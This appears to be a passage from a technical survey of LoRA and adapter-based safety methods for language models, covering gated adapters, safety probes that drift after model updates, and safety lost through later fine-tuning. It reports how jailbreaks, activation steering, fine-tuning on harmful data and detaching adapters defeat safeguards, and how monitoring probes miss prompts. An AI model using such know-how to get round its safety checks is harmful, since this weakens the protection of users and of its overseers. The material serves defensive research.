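The researchers then added a detector, a ladder network trained on the AEGIS2.0 prompts. If it classifies a prompt as safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers exactly as before. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, λ drops to a chosen lower value, which is 0 in the table. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is safer. The JailbreakBench column gives the percentage of safe answers to 100 harmful requests.

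| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15 |
| Always-on LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66 |
| Improved ladder network, switched | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74 |
| Duplicate-layer adapter, switched | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55 |

The switched ladder network was at least as safe as the always-on LoRA and lost much less general ability. The switched duplicate-layer adapter kept nearly all the base model's ability but was less safe. Because the baseline is a LoRA, these results don't show how either adapter compares with full fine-tuning.

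Most of the gain in general ability seems to come from the switch. Without it, the duplicate-layer adapter lost nearly as much on MT-Bench as the LoRA did. Krishna and colleagues didn't try the same switch with an ordinary LoRA, which might have done equally well but taken more compute to run.

The base model answers every prompt that the detector passes, so any loss on MMLU's harmless exam questions must come from the detector's false alarms. The ladder network lost 2.5 points, so the detector flagged at least 2.5% of the questions. The duplicate-layer adapter used the same detector but lost only about 1 point, presumably because it answered the flagged questions better.

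That difference is a reason to be cautious about the ladder network's safety scores. On flagged prompts, the network generated the text alone, at a setting where its prose was poor. Some of its 74 safe answers may have been text too garbled to do harm rather than good refusals.

### CLEAR's sliding gate

CLEAR (continuous latent adapter routing), a method from August 2026, puts a gate on an ordinary LoRA. Each adapted layer computes

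h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

where h is the layer's input, ΔW is the LoRA's correction and g(x) is the gate's score for the prompt x, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 applies nine-tenths of the correction, and a score of 0.05 applies a twentieth. A doubtful prompt therefore gets a partial correction, where an on-off switch would have to choose. But the score comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly zero, so even a plainly harmless answer may change slightly.

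*MoGU* (2024) had already weighted adapters by prompt. It trained one LoRA to comply with everything and another to refuse everything, with a router in each layer to weight their outputs. *MoGU V2* (2025) kept routers only in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart.

CLEAR's gate is a small network that takes as input the base model's hidden states at three middle and late layers. CLEAR's LoRA appears to sit in every layer, judging by the number of trained parameters. The system would therefore have to run the prompt through the base model to compute the gate's score, then either run the prompt again with the LoRA or apply the LoRA only to the answer.

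The gate and the LoRA have separate training goals. The gate has two losses:

classification loss = −y log g(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(x))

margin loss = max(0, m − (g(harmful) − g(harmless)))

In the classification loss, y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This loss weights four kinds of prompt differently: plainly harmful, disguised harmful, plainly harmless, and harmless but suspicious-looking. The margin loss applies to hard pairs, in which the gate scores a harmless prompt nearly as high as a harmful one. If the required gap m is 0.7 and the gate scores the harmful prompt 0.8 and the harmless one 0.5, the gap is only 0.3 and the loss is 0.4.

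The LoRA learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and a penalty keeps its weights small. The prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set, which has about 262,000 examples, roughly half of them harmful. On Gemma-2-2B, training the gate with only a plain classification loss raised attack success from 0% to 3.25% and over-refusal from 9.6% to 14.4%.

### Where CLEAR gains and loses

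CLEAR was compared with full supervised fine-tuning and an always-on LoRA, with all three trained on the same dataset. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model and method | HarmBench attack success | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
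| Llama-3-8B, before training | 32.3% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 52.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 94.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% | 48.3% |
| Always-on LoRA | 0.0% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 50.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 92.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, before training | 9.5% | 48.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
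| Always-on LoRA | 1.0% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% | 47.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% | 53.2% |

CLEAR's main advantage is in mathematics. On Llama, it scored about 7 points higher on GSM8K than either alternative, but slightly below the original model. The three methods barely differ in attack success, where 0.5% is about two prompts.

However, CLEAR had the lowest MMLU score on Llama, 3.1 points below the original model. The score should hardly have changed if the gate had stayed near zero on the exam questions. MMLU includes virology and computer security, so the gate may have reacted to the vocabulary of those subjects.

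CLEAR also refused 24 of 250 harmless XSTest prompts (9.6%) on Gemma, compared with 11 for the always-on LoRA and 13 for full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of four gate designs, over-refusal on Gemma ranged from 6.0% to 14.4%. The scoring counted an answer as a refusal only if it opened with a stock refusal phrase, which may explain why the always-on LoRA on Llama seemed to refuse fewer harmful XSTest prompts than the original model, even though it resisted every HarmBench request.

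The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution because the training also differed. Full fine-tuning and the always-on LoRA were trained on both harmless and harmful prompts, while CLEAR's LoRA was trained only on harmful ones and had the penalty on its weights. The comparison didn't include CLEAR's own LoRA with the gate held open, which would have separated the gate's effect from these differences.

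Results on four Qwen2.5 models raise the same doubt about the gate. Its AUROC rose from 0.78 on the 0.5B model to 0.96 on the 7B model, but attack success was at most 2% at every size and only 0.25% on the smallest. The average gap between the gate's scores for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.09 on the 0.5B model and 0.24 on the 7B model. With gaps that small, the LoRA probably acts on many harmless prompts almost as strongly as on harmful ones. The 7B model's GSM8K score still stayed at 82.2%, so the LoRA's small size may protect general ability as much as the gate does.

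Developers can also add CLEAR to a model that has already had safety training. On a 7B Alpaca model trained with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, CLEAR cut attack success from 22.5% to 0.5%. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 9.2%, and MMLU fell from 40.1% to 37.1%. Another Llama-3-8B variant used representation rerouting, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it begins to produce harmful output. This variant kept more general ability than CLEAR and refused 2.4% of harmless prompts, but attack success was 15.5%.

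CLEAR reduces training memory but not training time. On Llama it needed less than half the memory of full fine-tuning but took just as long, about five hours. On Gemma it took about an hour longer.

### Gates that watch the answer

A gate that looks only for harmful prompts will switch the adapter on even when the base model was going to refuse anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, addressed this with a method called SafeSwitch, which multiplies two estimates:

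P(harmful answer) = P(prompt is harmful) · P(model complies)

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a prompt is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. If the product is above 0.5, it adds a trained correction to the base model's final layer, which makes the model write a refusal with an explanation. If a prompt is 90% likely to be harmful but the model is only 30% likely to comply, the product is 0.27 and the correction stays off. The SafeSwitch paper reports about 80% fewer harmful outputs on safety benchmarks and notes that the correction would cause over-refusal if it were always on.

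Ma and colleagues' SafeRI repeats the check before every token. A linear classifier reads the model's final internal state and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the LoRA switches on for the next eight tokens, and each new estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. The estimate comes too late to change the current token, so the correction starts with the next one.

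To match this timing in the training data, the researchers took harmful answers and located the point where each one turned unsafe. They trained the classifier to recognise that point and the LoRA to continue from it with a phrase such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe answer.

They tested the same LoRA with and without the gate, a control that CLEAR lacks. On Qwen3.5-9B, the gate brought XSTest accuracy back to the base model's 90.5% and the general average back to 67.6. The average across five safety tests was 88.9, compared with 86.6 for the base model and 89.4 with the LoRA always on. The gate recovered nearly all the lost ability and gave up a little safety. The trade-off was less favourable on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, where XSTest accuracy fell from 89.6% to 85.5% even with the gate.

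SafeRI did little against a persistent attacker. With ten attempts per request, the PAIR attack succeeded on 25.3% of requests against the base Qwen3.5-9B model and 24.1% against the model with SafeRI. SafeRI also raised the average time per answer on a set of harmful prompts from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds, even though the answers were shorter.

### Can the gate recognise harm?

The switched Zephyr adapters and CLEAR both assume that a small network can detect harmfulness from a model's internal states. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the states of several chat models, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

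The classifier detected far fewer harmful prompts on other datasets. When built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with BeaverTails prompts as the harmful examples, it detected 29% of HarmBench prompts and 42% of AdvBench prompts. When trained with a different harmful dataset, it detected 8% and 15%, respectively.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama classifiers still marked roughly 80–90% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When the researchers asked the same chat models to classify prompts directly, accuracy was at least 96%. The models could evidently recognise harm, but the classifiers had learned to detect phrasing and alarming words instead.

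These results are close to a worst case. When all the prompts with a given label come from one dataset, a classifier can succeed by recognizing the dataset. CLEAR's training set includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks, which should remove the easiest shortcuts.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a smaller drop when they used more varied data. They trained linear classifiers on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for unseen HarmBench prompts was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the message and used the model's state at the end of that instruction. Across datasets, asking for the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

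A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts at a strict threshold. David and Fomin describe their detection rate at 1% false alarms as in the range of the 43% reported in a related study. A gate set at that threshold would miss more than half of the harmful prompts from an unfamiliar source.

The main results for the Zephyr adapters and CLEAR only partly test this weakness. The test prompts came from different datasets than the gates' training prompts, which is a fair check on unfamiliar wording. But they were plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and a gate is most likely to miss harmful requests that a jailbreak disguises.

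The CLEAR paper tests one stronger attack on Gemma, which directly alters the model's internal states to make a harmful answer more likely. It succeeded 0% to 18% of the time against CLEAR, depending on the layer, and 31% to 54% against the always-on LoRA. But in this test CLEAR also used the gate's score to pull suspicious states back towards those of harmless prompts. The result therefore includes the effect of an extra defence, and it is weak evidence of how well CLEAR resists an attacker who can only type prompts.

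### After a miss and after a false alarm

The cost of a gate's mistake depends on what the adapter and the base model do next.

| Design | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled adapter with a switch | The base model answers as if there were no adapter | At λ = 0 the adapter writes the whole answer, which may be clumsy or a needless refusal |
| CLEAR | The LoRA acts weakly, so safety depends mostly on the base model's own training | The LoRA acts strongly on a harmless prompt, a kind it never saw in training |
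| SafeRI | The gate can still catch the harm at a later token, but the user may have seen the earlier ones | The LoRA interrupts for at least eight tokens, after which the base model can resume |

For an on-off switch, the overall attack success rate is

m · a_off + (1 − m) · a_on

where m is the share of harmful prompts that the gate misses, a_off is the attack success rate on those prompts and a_on is the rate on the prompts it catches. Suppose the gate misses 10%, the base model gives a harmful answer to 60% of those, and the adapter fails on 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 6% + 1.8% = 7.8%. A perfect adapter would still leave 6%, so at that point only a better gate or a safer base model would help much.

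A developer should measure a_off on the harmful prompts the gate misses, not on harmful prompts in general, because wording that hides the harm from the gate may also hide it from the base model. A miss is far more serious with a model like Zephyr, which answered only 15 of 100 harmful requests safely, than with one that already refuses most of them.

If the gate flags 4% of harmless prompts and the adapter refuses 70% of those, false alarms cause refusals on 2.8% of all harmless prompts. Lowering the gate's threshold would catch more harmful prompts but raise this figure. Krishna and colleagues suggest making λ vary smoothly with the detector's score, which would make both missed harmful prompts and false alarms less severe.

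### Measuring the gate separately

A developer can't judge a gate from the answers alone, because a miss goes unnoticed if the base model refuses anyway, and a false alarm goes unnoticed if the adapter still gives a good answer. The developer should record the gate's score for each labelled prompt before looking at any answers. As with a detection adapter, the most useful figure is the share of harmful prompts the gate catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tests should include at least one harmful dataset that was left entirely out of training, as David and Fomin's did.

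If the gate will run with the adapter off, the base model should also compute the internal states for these scores with the adapter off. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) suggests that safety LoRAs can shift harmless prompts towards the side that a detector labels harmful.

A gate that reads the answer needs a different test, because it should react to what the model is writing and not just to the topic. Ma and colleagues paired safe and unsafe answer openings for the same XSTest prompts. Their gate caught 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its warnings were correct. They also examined what first triggered the gate during two safety benchmarks and judged 4–8% of these activations to be false alarms. This is a share of activations, not the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts.

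To measure how the gate's errors affect the answers, the developer can run the same safety and over-refusal tests four times: with the gate forced shut, forced open so that the adapter is always on, working normally, and set by the true labels. The run with true labels shows how well the model would do with this adapter and a perfect gate. The gate's mistakes account for the gap between that run and the normal one. If the gap is small but the answers are still unsafe, the developer should retrain the adapter rather than change the gate.

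## Keeping an adapter working when the base model changes

An adapter learns from the internal states of one base model. A detector learns which patterns in those states occur with harmful text, and a response adapter learns what to add to them. When developers later release a new version of the base model, fine-tune it on their own data or compress it to save memory, the states change but the adapter's weights stay the same.

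A LoRA-adapted layer computes (W + (α/r)BA)h, where h is the layer's input. Updating the base model changes W, and it also changes h because the earlier layers change. B and A stay the same, so the adapter applies a correction learned for the old model to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Some updates stop the adapter from loading. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3-1.7B and its successor Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28 and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. Other failures are harder to notice. They also trained small LoRAs to tag films the way individual users would, then swapped the base model, Qwen3-4B, for a later release with the same architecture. The adapters loaded without an error, but they were 7.2 percentage points less accurate and changed 23% of the answers that had been right.

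Operators have a reason to take that risk, because retraining adapters takes a lot of compute. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours for every update. When they reused an old LoRA on four updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse on all four than on the original model, though still better than no adapter. Both papers tested ordinary tasks, where a loss of accuracy soon shows, but a safety detector can go badly wrong while its usual test score hardly changes.

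### Why the threshold can fail when the ranking holds

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Scores for harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3, so the detector catches 75% of them. An update to the base model then moves every score by the same amount.

| Shift in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
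|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shifting all scores equally doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on their order, but it can move many prompts across the fixed threshold. A change in spread can also move prompts across it. If the harmless scores kept their mean but their standard deviation grew to 1.5, false alarms would rise to 6%.

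### Frozen probes after 16 public updates

In November 2026, Shire and Kim measured this effect on real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes, the simplest detection adapters, on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor and changed nothing else. They did this for 16 updates to public models of up to nine billion parameters and repeated two on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

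The table shows five of them. The false-alarm column gives the rate after the update divided by the rate before, averaged over many random splits of the test prompts.

| Update | Change in false alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pretrained to chat version | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both pretrained | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
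| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both chat versions | × 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last step of its training | × 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the worst case, shown in the first row, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. False alarms rose more on safe prompts that contain alarming words. At one middle layer, the same update raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the probe flagged from 5% to 48%.

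The second Mistral update caused the more dangerous kind of failure. The probe flagged far fewer prompts and missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones, almost exactly as in the −1 row of the worked example. An operator who watched only for complaints about false alarms would have thought the detector had improved. This was the only such case, so it can't show how common these failures are.

False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the study's first phase, but in only two of nine in the second, where they fell by more than half in another. Most first-phase updates turned a pretrained model into a chat model, while most second-phase updates replaced one chat model with another or added a training step. The phases also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the gap to the kind of update. The second phase is closer to what an operator of a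 chat model would face, and failures in three of nine updates are still too many to assume that an adapter will keep working after an update.

### Updates that are meant to improve safety

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, using LoRAs trained either on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The frozen threshold missed its target by more than five times as much with PKU-SafeRLHF as with Alpaca, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. After 25 training steps, false alarms at the worst layer were 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 times with Alpaca. Longer training didn't make the problem worse.

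A second safety dataset gave similar results, but some of its conversations contained test prompts. Each result also comes from a single training run on one model. Even so, an operator who adds a safety LoRA to a model that already has a detector has particular reason to recheck the detector.

### Resetting the threshold

The repair takes little work and no new labels if the operator has kept the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold. The operator runs them through the updated model, scores them with the old probe and sets the new threshold so that 1% of the scores exceed it. In all nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

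With 1,000 stored prompts, only about ten lie above a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate could be roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. The stored prompts should also resemble real traffic. The operator should control who can change the set, because anyone who can add harmful prompts to it can raise the threshold and make the detector miss harmful prompts.

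Resetting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but may not restore detection. After the worst Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught with its new threshold fell from 39.6% to 35.1%, and on the second dataset from 71.3% to 62.6%. After the other first-phase updates, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

These were linear probes. When Shire and Kim repeated the first phase with a small neural network that had one hidden layer, false alarms at least doubled in seven of nine comparisons, compared with eight of nine for the linear probes. Side networks and LoRA detectors also depend on the base model's states, so it is reasonable to expect the same from them, but that is an inference.

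### When the ranking falls too

Resetting the threshold can't help if the detector no longer scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two models, for four monitoring tasks and at six layers. Compressing the model's weights to fewer bits rarely harmed the probes. After fine-tuning with LoRA or a compressed variant of it, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it ended below 0.70. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with drops of at least 0.05 in 57% of all cases, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest.

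This looks inconsistent with the tiny AUROC changes in the other study. One possible reason is that Duan pooled all six layers, while Shire and Kim took their main results from the layer where each probe had worked best.

The updated model usually still contains the signal, even when the old probe can't detect it. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A repair without labelled data also worked, by a fairly lenient standard, in all 111 cases that needed one. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that maps the new states back onto the old ones. But when Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, the false alarm rate often stayed well off target, so the operator still has to check the threshold afterwards.

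### When later training weakens safety

An operator can also undo an adapter's work by adding another one. If a safety LoRA and a task LoRA correct the same matrix, the layer uses

W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

where the weights λ set the strength of each correction. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) describes this kind of weighted sum as a way to combine safety with other skills. The trouble is that each adapter usually learned its correction without the other present. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four sound adapters into Llama 3.1 8B one after another cut its GSM8K score from 70.7% to 60.3%, and that adding them at half strength restored it to 70.5%. That experiment measured mathematics and coding, not safety, but there is no obvious reason why refusals would be immune.

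Training a safety adapter further on a new task can also erase much of its safety training. In the experiments in *LoRI* (2025), this happened to an ordinary safety LoRA when it was trained next on language understanding, mathematics or coding. The loss was worst for language understanding, which had about 170,000 training examples. A version that froze the LoRA matrix A and trained only a tenth of the entries in matrix B preserved safety best.

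Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, and attack success rose from 3% to 87%. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, report a smaller rise for the same model and dataset, from 0% to between 24% and 32%. The two papers used different training settings and different measures. Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Bach and Tran used a safety classifier. Attack success clearly rose in both papers, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the measure.

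### Safe LoRA's projection

Safe LoRA was an early repair for this problem, and later methods often use it as a baseline. It needs no data and no further training, only the weights of the chat model and of the pretrained model it came from. For each layer that the LoRA changes, it does the following:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights. The difference, V, stands for what alignment training added.
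2. Project the LoRA's correction onto the directions that V covers, using C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. (In practice, Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation.)
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the original correction and the projected one.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace the correction with its projection. Otherwise leave it alone.

In two dimensions, suppose V covers only the horizontal direction and a correction is (1, 4). Its projection is (1, 0), and the similarity between the two is 1/√17, or about 0.24. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA replaces the correction with its projection, which removes the vertical component. A correction of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged.

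After Alpaca training on Llama 2 7B Chat, Safe LoRA cut attack success from 86.7% to 6.7%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.06 to 5.62. In another test, where the training set mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8% and the summary score fell by less than a point.

### CSULoRA's softer shrinkage

A hard projection can discard useful learning along with the harm. In May 2026, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, proposed shrinking the suspect parts instead. Their method also starts from V, but it compares both the inputs that a correction responds to and the outputs that it produces. This splits the correction into four blocks: one that matches V on both sides, two that match on one side, and one that matches on neither. CSULoRA keeps the first block and multiplies each of the others by

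γ = 1/(1 + E/(E_match + 0.05 · E_total))

Here E is the block's energy, the sum of its squared entries, and E_match is the energy of the block that matches on both sides. Suppose the matching block has an energy of 20, the two half-matching blocks have 10 each, and the last has 60. The inner denominator is 20 + 5 = 25. Each half-matching block keeps 1/(1 + 10/25), or 71%, of its size, and the last block keeps 1/(1 + 60/25), or 29%. The method then compresses the result back to the LoRA's original rank, so the new file can replace the old one directly.

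The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on 19,000 ordinary instruction examples and 1,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The table gives attack success on AdvBench, then the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% / 73.6% | 2.5% / 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% / 83.0% | 48.9% / 84.4% |
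| Safe LoRA | 62.1% / 80.9% | 4.0% / 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2% | 1.4% / 85.8% |

CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than before fine-tuning. On Llama, it kept about 60% of the gain in following instructions. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but had no effect on Llama at its default threshold, so a setting that works on one model may not work on another. The test was narrow, with a single set of plain harmful requests and a judge that looked only for refusal phrases. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also point out that V is only a proxy for safety, since it contains everything else the model learned in the same training.

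Both methods suit a model whose safety training changed all the weights. If the safety training used a rank-16 LoRA, V covers at most 16 of the 4,096 directions in a typical layer, so nearly all of an unrelated later update would fall outside V. Safe LoRA would delete almost all of that update, and CSULoRA would shrink it to about a twentieth of its size. Neither paper tests this case.

A developer who controls the later training can try to preserve refusals during it. Bach and Tran add a penalty when the logits of a few refusal words, such as "I" and "cannot", move away from their values in the original model. After Alpaca training, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 0–3% of the time with the penalty on "I" alone, compared with 15–16% with Safe LoRA. The penalty may do less to preserve safe answers that don't use those words.

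### Measuring safety together with capability

A fine-tuned model can look unsafe because its answers no longer make sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, June 2026). Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless, harmless replies as harmful. For one 4B Qwen model, the measured harm rate rose from 27% to 49%.

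Judges that search for refusal phrases have the same weakness, since gibberish contains no refusal. A ladder adapter in the previous section showed the opposite error, receiving a good safety score because its text was too poor to be useful. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with a measure of the same model's ability to write coherent answers.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that developers should first choose training settings for performance on the intended task, as they would in practice, and then measure safety. In many earlier studies, researchers picked the settings more or less arbitrarily. These settings matter because harm rates often rose in the first one or two passes through the data and fell again later. Safety results also depend on the test prompts used, and an 8B Llama model trained on GSM8K was safer than the original on one benchmark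 but less safe on another.

The results for Safe LoRA show that a safety gain can come with a large loss of accuracy. On the same 8B model and dataset, the safest Safe LoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Most developers would prefer a less strict version, which kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. On an 8B Qwen model trained on science questions, Safe LoRA made both accuracy and safety worse.

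The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a reference language model. High perplexity can mean that the safety judge is scoring nonsense. Reading a few dozen answers would often reveal the same problem.

### Replacing an adapter or leaving it out

An unmerged adapter can be detached, which helps both operators and attackers. An operator who finds a fault can switch to an earlier version or load a corrected one without changing the base model. If the operator has merged the adapter, they must first restore the old weights.

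Anyone who has the open weights can load the base model without the adapter, which requires no training data and almost no skill. Publishing only a merged model prevents this if the base model isn't already public, but a determined person can still get around the safety training. Hsu and colleagues raised attack success on Llama 2 7B Chat, whose safety training was not in an adapter, from 3% to 96% with 100 harmful examples. A detachable adapter therefore suits a hosted service, where users can't access the weights.

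Someone can deploy the model without its adapter by mistake, so the serving software should refuse to start unless it finds the adapter version that the operator tested with that exact base model.

### A checklist for each update

The operator should go through these steps before users reach the updated model, and again after adding a second adapter or fine-tuning further.

1. Re-score the stored harmless prompts. Run them through the updated model and count how many the detector or gate flags at the old threshold. A stable AUROC is no reason to skip this.
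2. Reset the threshold on those prompts if the rate has moved, then confirm the new rate on harmless prompts that played no part in setting it.
3. Retest labelled harmful prompts at the new threshold, separately for each kind of harm and with some jailbreaks included. For a response adapter, test the answers as well, along with over-refusal and general ability, and read a sample.
4. Retrain the adapter if AUROC has fallen, or if it catches clearly fewer harmful prompts than before at the same false-alarm rate. For a probe, try realigning the states first. Then go back to the first step, because a retrained adapter needs a new threshold.

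## Comparing adapters with full safety fine-tuning

An adapter confines a safety change to a small set of added parameters, while full safety fine-tuning spreads it across all the model's weights. A fair comparison should vary only which parameters are trained, so both versions should have the same base model, data, training signal, amount of tuning and tests.

Few published comparisons change only the training method. The CLEAR experiments, for example, also changed the training data. Tuning effort is the easiest condition to overlook. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA did best at about ten times the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning. Using the same rate for both methods may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

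How adapters compare with full fine-tuning also depends on the model's task. A model that generates safe answers has to keep its other abilities, so the comparison depends largely on what the safety training damages. A classifier only has to sort prompts correctly, but a developer who fully fine-tunes a chat model into a classifier gets a separate guard model, because the new weights no longer suit conversation.

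### The safety tax

The case for LoRA in generation starts from a problem with full fine-tuning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) updated all the weights of s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, in five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They did this with two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a fixed one-line thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning before the answer.

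| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at mathematics and science than it had been before it learned to reason. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as this kind of drop, measured from the same model just before safety training:

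safety tax = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

For DirectRefusal the tax is 63.4 − 32.5 = 30.9 points, and for SafeChain it is 7.1.

SafeChain had a lower safety tax but also improved safety much less. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, it lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tax was low because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's text, so its style was already close to the model's own. On a third model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly.

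*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies that researchers have tried. Some rewrite the safety data, and one freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. LoRA goes further and freezes all the original parameters.

### LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means smaller models trained on its output. Two were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the third was a Llama model with 8 billion. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten. The LoRA adapter had rank 1 and was applied only to the MLP layers, which transform each token's internal state separately.

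After every training pass, the researchers saved the model and tested it. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge its answers to 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and measured reasoning with AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (science), and HumanEval and MBPP (coding). On each model, LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning clearly reduced it. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little on coding and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, although the 7B model sometimes improved.

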